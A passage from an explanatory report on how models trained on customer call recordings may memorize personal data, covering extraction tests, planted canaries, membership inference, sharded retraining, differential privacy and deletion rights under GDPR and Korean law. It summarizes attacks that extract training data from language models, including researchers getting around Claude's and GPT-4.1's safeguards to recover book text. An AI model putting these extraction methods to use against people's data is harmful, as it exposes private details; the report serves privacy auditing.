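Testers should therefore ask how many attempts it takes to get a detail out. If a detail appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

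1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a customer's phone number appears in 0.1 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt, a tester who runs the prompt once will almost certainly miss it. The chance of seeing the number at least once is about 63 per cent in 1,000 answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 90 per cent in 2,300.

Because the company holds the weights, it can calculate the phone number's probability without generating those answers. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the number in turn, which takes one pass through the model. The company could even test every call. Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking a whole 800-gigabyte training set would take one graphics chip more than 30 years. At that rate, the phone company's 6 gigabytes would take about three months, or three days on thirty chips.

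Hayes and colleagues decline to say what value of p is acceptable, because that depends on whether the text is, for example, a stock phrase or a phone number. It also depends on how often people use the model. If staff request 10,000 summaries a day with a prompt that reveals a phone number 0.1 per cent of the time, the number will appear about ten times a day. Limiting queries helps against outsiders but not against a thief who has copied the weights.

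### Searching free output

An outsider may not know how a real call begins. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two kinds of memorization. A training example is *discoverable* if the model completes it when given its true opening. It is *extractable* if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Readers of test reports should check which meaning of "extractable" applies, because Carlini and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the word for the completion test.

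To look for extractable data, the tester has the model generate a large amount of text from prompts that don't quote any real record. Software then finds strings that look like phone numbers, emails and addresses, and a second model can look for names and remarks about health. The tester checks each candidate against the training data to separate real details from invented ones.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered memorized text from GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, ranked it by how much more probable it was under GPT-2 than under a reference model, and chose 1,800 candidates. More than 600 were exact copies of training text. One gave a person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers, though only one training document contained them.

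Three years later, Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, only about 0.02 per cent of its output consisted of long copied passages, less than for the smallest open model they tried. They then found a way to make it stop responding like a chatbot, and it produced training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorized ones in 16.9 per cent.

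Their experiment also shows why a complete copy of the training data matters. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers checked the output against 9 terabytes of web text. They found 150 of 494 outputs by searching the internet by hand, but only 70 in their own collection. An auditor with an incomplete copy of the transcripts could mistake a real address for an invented one.

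### Planting invented records

The company can also hide its own secrets in the training data and see whether the model gives them back. Researchers call such records canaries. The method comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, and the phone company could follow it like this:

1. Write a sentence with a gap, such as "my customer code is" followed by six digits.
2. Fill the gap with random digits and put the sentence into invented calls. Plant some codes once and others 4, 16 or 64 times.
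3. Train a model with exactly the settings planned for the final one.
4. Calculate how probable the model finds each planted code, and rank it among all the codes that could have filled the gap.
5. Turn the rank into a score, called exposure.

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank)

There are 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes. A planted code that ranks first has an exposure of 19.9, the maximum, and one that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of 10. A code halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, which is typical of codes the model has never seen. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need with the model's help.

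Exposure can reveal memorization that doesn't yet appear in the model's answers. A code that ranks 1,000th is much easier to guess than it should be, even though 999 others are more probable. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses planted codes this way to detect slight memorization when generated answers show none.

Carlini and colleagues applied their method to Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of people. They planted phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion sequences. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 repetitions raised a phrase's exposure only to about 10. They also trained a smaller model in two ways that gave nearly identical accuracy but very different amounts of memorization. With one, a phrase could be extracted after nine repetitions. The phone company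 should therefore plant its codes in trial runs, while it can still change the settings.

Invented records are also easier to handle. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can inspect them without intruding on anyone, and can repeat them to test how well the model protects a secret that several people share, whereas repeating a real customer's details would put that customer at greater risk.

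Planted records made of random digits unlike anything else in the data measure something close to the worst case, while ordinary sentences give a more typical picture. Neither kind can show whether a particular customer's address is in the weights. Planted records can also interfere with each other. According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), an audit that plants all its records in one training run needs much less computation than one that trains many models, but it detects less.

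### Membership inference

Because models are often more confident about records they have seen, a simple membership test scores each record by how probable the model finds it and labels everything above some threshold as training data. Two rates describe its errors:

- The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test correctly labels as training data.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly labels as training data.

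A tester can raise the true-positive rate by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false-positive rate. The useful figure is therefore the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone steals 10,000 calls, 1,000 of which the company used for training, and wants to know which ones. A test with a true-positive rate of 10 per cent finds 100 of the training calls. If its false-positive rate is also 10 per cent, it wrongly labels 900 other calls, so the thief learns almost nothing. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, only 9 of the 109 calls it picks out are wrong.

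Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue against judging membership inference tests by average accuracy. They compare two tests with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of people perfectly and guesses for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for anyone, and only the first harms anybody. A simple test they tried on an image classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time overall but identified no training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

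The likelihood ratio attack takes into account that some records are easy for every model to predict. The tester trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and measures each model's error on it. This gives one range of errors for models trained on the record and another for models that were not. The tester then checks which range better fits the error of the model under investigation. The attack identified about ten times as many training records as earlier methods at low false-positive rates.

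In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models at a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 million web texts each. They report the probability that the test scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under typical training conditions, this probability never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Since this is one of the strongest tests available, tests that need less computation are unlikely to do better on such models.

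The same experiment shows that membership and extraction are separate risks. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently labelled as training data, 713 were labelled correctly. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

This test would be expensive for the phone company. Hayes and colleagues used 128 comparison models for each attack. If one training run costs €300,000, 128 runs cost €38.4 million. The company could instead write 2,000 invented calls, add a random half to the training data and hold back the rest. Because it knows which calls it added, it can count false positives and false negatives using a single trained model. To measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 per cent, it should hold back several thousand calls, because 0.1 per cent of 1,000 is only one call.

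Some companies hope to avoid the risk by sharing synthetic text generated by a model instead of the model itself. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested this with planted records in two settings, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In the first, tests with access to the model identified 14.8 per cent of the records, while tests that used only the generated text identified at most 10.4 per cent. In the second, the figures were 94.1 per cent and at most 5.0 per cent. Sharing generated text reduced the risk in both settings, but only a little in the first.

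### From famous novels to hospital records

Recent work on copyright shows how much a model can memorize. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, about 10 characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would reproduce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly the whole text.

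Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards to stop it from reproducing training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between August and September 2025. Their best runs on the same Harry Potter book recovered 95.8 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book.

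These results are weak evidence about how likely a model is to memorize one customer's phone call, because a famous novel, unlike a phone call, appears on the web in many copies and quotations. They do show that a model's refusal to repeat a text is poor evidence that the text is missing from its weights.

The closest evidence on the kind of data the phone company has comes from a hospital. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained existing models further on a smaller, specialized dataset. One dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries from an orthopaedics department. The models learned to write follow-up plans, and patients' names appeared only in the input, not in the plans.

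The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name. The models rarely produced the right name in the right place. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, did so once before fine-tuning and once after. When the researchers added the first letter of the name to the prompt, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, though both counts covered 15 different names. They also counted any name that appeared anywhere in the hospital's data, and the 3B version's matches rose from 945 (558 different names) to 4,803 (1,236 different names).

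The counts before fine-tuning matter because the original models had presumably not been trained on these private records, so their matches must be mostly common German names that they could guess. Reporting only the 4,803 would have overstated the effect of the hospital's data by including such guesses. For two larger models, with 8 and 12 billion weights, fine-tuning even reduced the number of exact matches.

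Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are guesses of this sort. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. When prompted with the training text that preceded each item, the largest model produced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. But in successful cases the prompt usually contained most of the answer already, often the writer's name and employer, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Among cases with few such hints, the success rate was almost zero in every language. Eight membership tests did little better than chance.

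This is strong evidence that testers should check prompts for hints, but it does not show that the phone company's model is safe. Luo and colleagues tested models trained on a huge collection of web text, while the company would train on a small set of calls several times over. Excluding prompts with many hints may also leave out some details that the model did memorize.

These extraction results all come from text, while South Korea's exception is meant largely for data such as video and voices. The percentages do not apply to such data, but parts of the method do. Membership inference needs only the model's error on a record, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed their version on an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues describe another kind of leak in face recognition, called model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a blurred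 picture of someone the system recognizes without recovering any particular photograph.

An exact match is a poor test for audio, since a generated recording could differ in every detail and still be recognizable as a customer's voice. If the phone company trained on audio, it could ask consenting employees to read invented calls aloud, add half of the recordings to the training data, and check whether listeners or voice-recognition software can identify the speakers in the model's output. A hospital that trains on scans could not invent patients so easily, but it could ask volunteers for scans and hold half of them back from training.

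### What makes memorization more likely

Repeating text in the training data usually makes a model much more likely to memorize it. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 tests, models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but became steadily more likely to do so as the number of copies grew. This is one reason to remove duplicates before training, but doing so won't protect an address that a customer reads out in four different calls, because the calls are not copies of each other.

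In the hospital study, Szep and colleagues found that how often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the documents' headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made its training steps about ten times larger. They suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. The phone company therefore shouldn't limit its tests to the customers who call most often.

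Larger models memorize more. In the 2022 tests, the larger models in a family memorized two to five times as much as the smaller ones. In Hayes and colleagues' Enron experiment, the single-answer method recovered 0.76 per cent of the emails from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and 3.07 per cent from one with 12 billion. The 2025 membership tests suggest that the size of the model relative to its data also matters. Larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of data stayed the same, but when the data grew in proportion to the model, the risk rose and fell with no steady trend.

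Even small models can memorize rare content. *The Secret Sharer* describes a small model trained on 5 megabytes of financial news with one added sentence containing an invented social security number. Given the first few digits, the model produced the rest, though it was far too small to store the whole text. In the 2025 membership tests, texts were easier to identify if they were longer, contained unusual words, or appeared late in training. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which languages with less training data tended to show more memorization than similar languages with more. A company that records calls in several languages should test each language separately.

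Fine-tuning on a small private dataset adds to the risk because developers usually go through the data several times. Szep and colleagues trained for 10 to 25 passes. If the phone company trains for 10 passes and a customer gives her address in all four calls, the model will process the address 40 times. In the 2025 tests, a model trained on its data once had a membership score of 0.620, while another of the same size trained twice on half as much data had a score of 0.744. A different model's score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

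Developers can't rely on the usual signs of overtraining to detect memorization. They normally stop training when the model's performance on new text stops improving, but *The Secret Sharer* found that memorization starts well before that point. Methods that limit the influence of each record, such as differential privacy, address memorization more directly.

### Why a failed attempt does not prove absence

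Most individual records cannot be extracted. Even with unlimited attempts, more than 90 per cent of the Enron emails were not recoverable from Pythia 2.8B. The 2022 tests found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data. If the phone company picks a customer at random and fails to extract her calls, the model has most likely not memorized them.

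A test may also fail to find data that the model has memorized. In the 2022 experiments, the same 6-billion-weight model completed 33 per cent of passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text and 65 per cent when prompted with 450, so the shorter prompts missed about half of what the longer ones found. Similarly, a tester who had tried only ordinary prompts on ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorized very little.

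Testing only a sample of customers adds further uncertainty. Suppose the model has memorized the addresses of 500 of the company's 500,000 customers, or one in a thousand. If testers check 3,000 customers chosen at random, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding no memorized addresses in the sample therefore makes a total much above 500 unlikely, but it could easily happen if the total were 100 or 200. Checking every customer would remove this uncertainty, but a better prompt might still extract addresses that the test missed.

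The company can judge how reliable a negative result is by running the same test on its planted codes. Suppose the test finds most of the codes planted 64 times and a third of those planted 4 times. If it finds no real account numbers, that is fairly good evidence that the model has memorized few of them, as long as the real numbers resemble the planted codes. If it finds none of the planted codes, either the model has memorized very little or the test is too weak to tell. Comparing exposure scores can help distinguish these cases, because a weak prompt doesn't affect a code's rank among all possible codes. If the planted codes rank near the top even though the test extracted none of them, the company needs a stronger extraction test before it draws any conclusion about its customers' data.

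## Choices before training that make later removal cheaper

Trial runs with planted codes may show that the phone company's model memorizes too much, or they may show no sign of this and still leave some doubt. Either way, about 1,000 customers a year will ask for deletion. The company can reduce the cost of handling those requests, but only through decisions it makes before the final training run.

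### Use less data

If a customer's calls never enter the training set, there is nothing from them to remove from the model. The company could first train on the calls of 25,000 customers, a twentieth of the total, and check how much the other 475,000 improve the model. With the smaller dataset, only about 50 of the yearly removal requests would concern the training data. If a full training costs €300,000, as assumed earlier, retraining every month would cost about €180,000 a year with the small dataset and €3.6 million with the full one.

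The smaller dataset will probably make the model less accurate. In *Machine Unlearning*, models trained on a fraction of the data were consistently less accurate than those trained with methods that used all of it. The phone company would have to measure how much accuracy it loses on its own task. The other 1.9 million recordings are hard to justify if the small model catches 88 of 100 staged scams and the full model 90, but not if the small model catches only 70.

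A smaller dataset may also leave the remaining customers more exposed, because a large model has more room to memorize each customer's data. The company should therefore consider a smaller model too. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5, on medical conversations containing invented personal details. An attacker who knew a patient's name and a summary of the symptoms had five guesses at the patient's email address. Fine-tuning raised the attacker's success rate by 13.84 percentage points for the model with 14 billion weights and by 4.78 points for the 7-billion model, but did not raise it for the 3-billion model.

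### Remove duplicates

Removing repeated text takes few resources and shortens training. According to *Merlin* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, exact duplicates made up between 6.7 and 21.67 per cent of three large text collections, and removing them reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Removing duplicates usually doesn't reduce accuracy. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes it as standard practice that also improves how models handle new text.

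Exact matching misses near-copies, though. *Merlin* cites a finding that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies do. The phone company might have two transcripts of one call, made by different software and differing in a few words. Near-copies can also make a later deletion incomplete, because engineers who remove one transcript may leave the other in the training set.

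Removing duplicate records doesn't help when a customer gives the same address in four different calls. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts duplicate removal to personal details by dropping every record that contains a repeated email address. The phone company would lose a lot of useful conversation that way. It could instead keep the address in one call and mask it in the other three. The model would then process the address 10 times in ten training passes instead of 40, which lowers the risk of memorization but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models memorize some strings earlier than others even when all of them occur equally often.

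### Strip identifiers

Software can also search for names, addresses and numbers in the transcripts and replace them with labels. Furukawa and Oprea did this with Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open tool. It missed nearly half the mentions of places, and sometimes missed street addresses or labelled them as people's names. It also masked harmless text, such as quantities of medication that looked like dates of birth.

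The models fine-tuned on masked data were only slightly worse at predicting text, but they had learned to write labels in place of personal details. This spoiled their answers when a task required those details, for example to edit a document the user had supplied. The model trained on unmasked data gave a usable answer every time, while the model trained on masked data did so in 64.3 per cent of medical cases and 84.8 per cent of legal ones.

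A summary saying that PERSON called about a SIM card sent to LOCATION is of little use to a security officer. The phone company could try replacing real details in the training data with realistic invented ones instead of labels. This would also help hide real details that the software missed, since a thief who extracted an address could not easily tell whether it was real. The company would still need to test whether the summaries repeat invented names in place of the caller's own.

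### Look personal data up when the model needs it

A company can keep customers' addresses in an ordinary database rather than in a model's weights. When a customer calls, software can fetch that person's record and add it to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the weights, so the company can honour a deletion request by erasing the record and any copies in the search index, logs and backups.

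Retrieval costs money with every call, because the software has to search and the model reads a longer prompt. It also needs strict access rules, since a search that fetches the wrong record discloses it immediately. Furukawa and Oprea's results suggest that retrieval may also be hard to combine with masking, because a model fine-tuned on labels may write a label where the retrieved address should go.

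Retrieval works best for facts about individuals, but the fraud detector has to learn what scams sound like, which is a pattern across many calls. Even so, the company could take a model that has never trained on customers' calls, show it the five confirmed scams most similar to each new call, and test how many scams it catches. If it caught nearly as many as the trained detector, the company could handle most deletion requests by editing a database.

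### Record whose data went where

Whatever the company does train on, it needs to be able to find again. Stripping names makes this harder, so it should give every transcript a code before it removes anything. For each transcript, a useful record would contain:

- the customer's code, with the key stored separately
- the employee on the line and, where the company can identify them, other people mentioned
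- the source file, with any duplicates and the changes made by filtering
- every model version and saved copy of the weights that the transcript influenced
- the software version, settings and random seeds for each training run

The record takes up 400 megabytes at 200 bytes per transcript, so storing it costs almost nothing. Most of the expense is writing the software and keeping the record accurate.

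The record shows who was in the training set, so it is itself personal data, and the company has to secure it and set a date for destroying it. But without the record, the company cannot tell a customer whether a model was trained on her calls. It should keep the record for as long as the model is in use, even if it destroys the transcripts earlier.

### Train in separable parts

Retraining is expensive mainly because every call can influence every weight. *Machine Unlearning* limits that influence with a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The phone company would apply it as follows:

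1. Shard. Divide the customers at random into 20 groups of 25,000, and put all of a customer's calls in the same group. Each group's data, or shard, has about 100,000 calls.
2. Isolate. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Slice. Divide each shard into, say, ten slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and save a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
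4. Aggregate. Run every new call through all 20 models and combine their answers by majority vote, or by averaging their probabilities.
5. Remove. When a customer asks for deletion, delete her calls, load the copy saved before her slice, and retrain that one model from there.

This is exact unlearning, because the other 19 models were never trained on her calls. Leaving slices aside, each deletion means retraining 5 per cent of the whole, which costs €15,000. Handling the year's 1,000 requests one at a time therefore takes the equivalent of 50 full trainings, against 1,000 without shards, but still costs €15 million.

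Step 1 matters because if the company scattered each customer's four calls at random, they would fall into 3.7 shards on average, and the 1,000 deletions would take about 186 trainings. Even when each customer's calls are kept together, an employee who answered 4,000 of the calls is in every shard, so removing that employee's data means retraining all 20 models.

Batching requests saves money but uses up the advantage of sharding. In a batch of 83, about one month's requests, each shard has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping any single request. The expected number of shards affected is

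20 × [1 − (19/20)⁸³] ≈ 19.7

so the company retrains almost everything.

| How the company handles requests | Shards retrained each time | Full trainings a year with 20 shards | Full trainings a year without shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Weekly, about 19 at once | 12.5 | 32.5 | 52 |
| Monthly, about 83 at once | 19.7 | 11.8 | 12 |

For monthly batches, sharding saves about €50,000 a year, which would barely cover the cost of the engineering. *Machine Unlearning* gives a rule of thumb that the benefit disappears above about three requests per shard, or 60 for 20 shards. The paper defends sharding by citing evidence that people request removal of around one record in a million, but the phone company expects requests from one customer in 500 every year.

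Slices reduce the compute needed for a single deletion by at most a third. Ten slices reduce it from 5 to 3.5 per cent of a full training run. They help much less when deletions are processed in monthly batches, because one of the roughly four requests in each shard usually falls in an early slice.

Grouping customers by how likely they are to ask would save more retraining. If the company could predict which tenth of its customers will make nine tenths of the requests, and put them in two shards, monthly retraining would affect about 8.8 shards each time and take the equivalent of 5.3 full trainings a year. But predicting who will exercise a legal right is profiling that needs its own justification, and few companies could predict it so well.

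Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. In *Machine Unlearning*, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the right answer was among the top five guesses of a model trained without sharding 92.87 per cent of the time. Sharding with majority voting lowered that by 16.14 points, and averaging the models' probabilities instead reduced the loss to 11.77 points. When the models started from one already trained on public data, top-five accuracy with 10 shards fell by less than 1 point. The phone company should therefore start from such a model too.

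Newer results partly support the method. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) used SISA for a small malware detector. Retraining one shard took about 6 seconds, and removing 1 per cent of the data from a shard lowered a standard accuracy score of 0.980 by at most 0.001. Both scores are for the sharded detector, so they don't measure how much sharding itself lowers accuracy. The full training time rose from 83 seconds with 5 shards to 326 with 20, so the phone company should check the assumption in its figures that 20 small trainings take as much computation as one large one.

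S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, try to recover the lost accuracy with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. They keep the exact guarantee for the retraining step but describe the distillation as an approximation with a small measured error. A company that uses their method should therefore not tell customers that the exact guarantee covers the whole system.

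Two more drawbacks apply to language models. Every call has to pass through 20 models, so running the detector could take up to 20 times as much compute. And if each model still has a billion weights, it has about 2 gigabytes of weights for 0.3 gigabytes of training text, which makes memorization more likely. Averaging the models' outputs would dilute a memorized address, but someone who stole the weights could query the one model that learned it. Smaller models would reduce both problems.

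A model with separable parts may suit the shared detector in Japan better. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines a model trained on public data with parts that different owners train on their own closed datasets, and users can leave out any part without retraining. Adding the owners' parts improved results by 41 per cent on average over 31 tasks. If one phone company withdrew from the project, the developer could drop its part, but removing one customer's data would still require retraining the part that learned from her calls.

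### Train with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. According to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), the usual method changes the ordinary training update in two ways. The program shrinks any transcript's contribution that exceeds a set size, and then adds random noise:

w_new = w_old − η × (1/B) × [clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise]

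The noise makes the final weights partly a matter of chance, so the guarantee is about probabilities. Let D be the company's calls and D′ the same calls with one removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible models,

P[training on D gives a model in A] ≤ e^ε × P[training on D′ gives a model in A] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection and more noise. The small allowance δ (delta) is normally set far below one divided by the number of people in the data, which for 500,000 customers is 0.000002.

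This gives a limit on membership inference in one step. A membership test looks at a model and answers yes or no, so let A be all the models for which the answer is yes. If the call was in the training data, the probability of a yes is the test's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of a yes is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 for each call and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit on the share of training calls correctly identified is 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27 per cent. The thief in the earlier example would on average identify at most about 3 of the 1,000 training calls, instead of 100. The limit holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented.

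But each customer has four calls, and removing each one can multiply the probability by e. Epsilon for the customer is therefore 4, and the limit rises to 54.6 × 0.1 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent, ignoring the small δ terms. The company can restore the lower limit by training on only one call per customer, or by limiting each customer's total contribution instead of each call's, which takes more noise. Anyone reading a privacy claim should check whether ε applies to a single call or to a customer. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that privacy loss accumulates over repeated analyses of the same data, so trial runs on real calls add to it too.

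In the largest test of the method on a language model, *VaultGemma* (2025), teams at Google trained a model with a billion weights from scratch at ε = 2. They prompted it with passages from about a million training samples and detected no memorization, while every comparable Gemma model trained without the method showed some. However, the guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times. Each repetition counted separately, so ε for such a document could reach 14, which gives almost no guarantee.

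VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, answered 11.24 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, against 39.75 per cent for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model trained without it. On easy science questions, the scores were 51.78 and 71.34 per cent. VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Training also needed 2,048 specialized chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. A batch that size would be a quarter of the phone company's calls.

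Fine-tuning an existing public model with differential privacy loses less accuracy than training one from scratch. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 recent Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, which the original model could hardly have known, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 per cent after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9 per cent, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 taught it roughly nothing new about these topics. The private models also tended to state wrong facts where they had failed to learn the right ones.

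These values of ε are also too large for the limit on an attack's true-positive rate to mean much. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent the limit is above 100 per cent. Real attacks may be far less successful, but the company would have given up accuracy for a guarantee that rules out nothing at that false-positive rate. A fraud detector also needs to notice new scams, and differential privacy suppresses rare information, such as a trick that appears in only three calls.

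Differential privacy with a small ε for each customer would give the company a better argument that the weights are anonymous and that deleting the transcripts is enough. It does not itself delete anything. *Machine Unlearning* notes that removing a record's influence completely would require ε = 0, at which the model could learn nothing from the data.

### What a regulator can still require

South Korea's exception is available only if pseudonymized or anonymous data would not do. A company can obtain it and still mask its transcripts without contradicting itself if it justifies each kind of data separately. For example, it may need the caller's hesitations and choice of words but not the account number. The trauma-care permit that 권 describes similarly let the developers record patients without asking first but required them to de-identify the footage.

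Differential privacy and sharding leave the recordings intact during training, but they can eliminate much or all of the benefit that justified the exception. If differential privacy reduced the number of staged scams the pilot model caught from 90 in 100 to 62, and a model trained on coded transcripts caught 60, the model trained on the original recordings would catch only two more. The company should therefore compare the models with the planned safeguards applied, and the PIPC should ask for that comparison.

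The PIPC could make any of these measures a condition of approval if it is necessary to protect people's rights and keep the processing secure, a limit that Shin & Kim describe. In its August release, the PIPC also expects controllers that handle sensitive data to draw up plans to reduce the risks they identify.

| Measure | Does it weaken the claim to need original data? | What a regulator could reasonably require |
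|---|---|---|
| Less data | Only if a small sample works as well | Results for several dataset sizes |
| Duplicate removal | No | In every project |
| Stripping identifiers | Yes, for the details removed | Removal of every detail the task doesn't need |
| Retrieval | Yes, if the model works without training on the data | A test, where the task depends on facts about individuals |
| Records | No | In every project |
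| Sharding | No | A cost estimate based on expected requests |
| Differential privacy | No, but it may cancel the benefit | A test at a stated ε per person, especially for sensitive data |

Requiring every developer to use sharding or differential privacy would be a mistake. A phone company that retrains monthly would gain almost nothing from sharding, while a hospital that expects three deletion requests a year might gain a great deal.

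The EU can reach similar results without an approval, because Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the design stage, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Japan does not review projects beforehand, so such duties would have to come from the PPC's forthcoming rules or from the contract between the parties.

The PIPC has to act early because a model already trained on all the calls together can't be sharded. 권 advises companies to plan how a trial will end as soon as they start writing the application, including whether they will destroy or transfer the data.

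## Answering a deletion request once the model is trained

Suppose the phone company has finished training its model and a customer asks it to delete everything it has about her. It holds four recordings and their transcripts, and the model's weights may also contain information about her. The company can delete the files quickly. What it must do about the model depends on which law applies, whether the weights do contain information about her, and how much effort a regulator would consider reasonable.

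### What a person can demand

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, applies on any of these grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its purpose
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue
- the controller used the data unlawfully
- EU or national law requires erasure
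- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

A controller may refuse a deletion request to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, a public-interest task set by law, public health or legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would probably make archiving, research or statistics impossible or seriously impair them. Because these exceptions apply only as far as they are needed, a controller may have to delete a file without having to retrain the model. If a hospital trained a research model on 40,000 scans and a patient asks it to delete three, it has to delete them, because losing them will hardly harm the research. Repeating a six-week training run for that patient might seriously impair the research, in which case the hospital could refuse.

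Under the right to object in Article 21, a controller that relies on a public-interest task must still show compelling grounds to reject an ordinary objection. If the objection is to research or statistics, the controller can reject it if the work is necessary for such a task. While the controller considers an ordinary objection, the person can have the data restricted, which means the controller stores it but generally does nothing else with it.

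Under Article 36 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, people who have obtained access to their data need no particular ground to require the controller to delete it, unless another statute requires the controller to collect it. The controller must also take steps to prevent anyone from recovering the deleted data. The Article 37 right to have processing suspended also has exceptions, for example where suspension would probably harm someone else. In July 2026, the PIPC (2026) advised public bodies that adopt AI to set up a procedure for both rights.

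According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), Article 11 of the GDPR, which largely exempts controllers who cannot identify a person, can also apply to models. A developer that cannot find someone in its model should tell them so, if possible, and explain what would help, such as a username, a recording or a prompt that makes the model output their details. It may use that information only to handle the request.

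### Filtering first or retraining first

Song Kyung Hee, the PIPC's chair, was asked in an August 2026 interview (MT's *Song Kyung-hee*) about a person whose name and phone number appear word for word in a chatbot's answer. Song said the company should first filter the information out of its answers, then partly adjust the model, and then consider retraining if necessary. Song also said companies should state in their privacy policies whether they trained on personal data, and give people a way to make requests.

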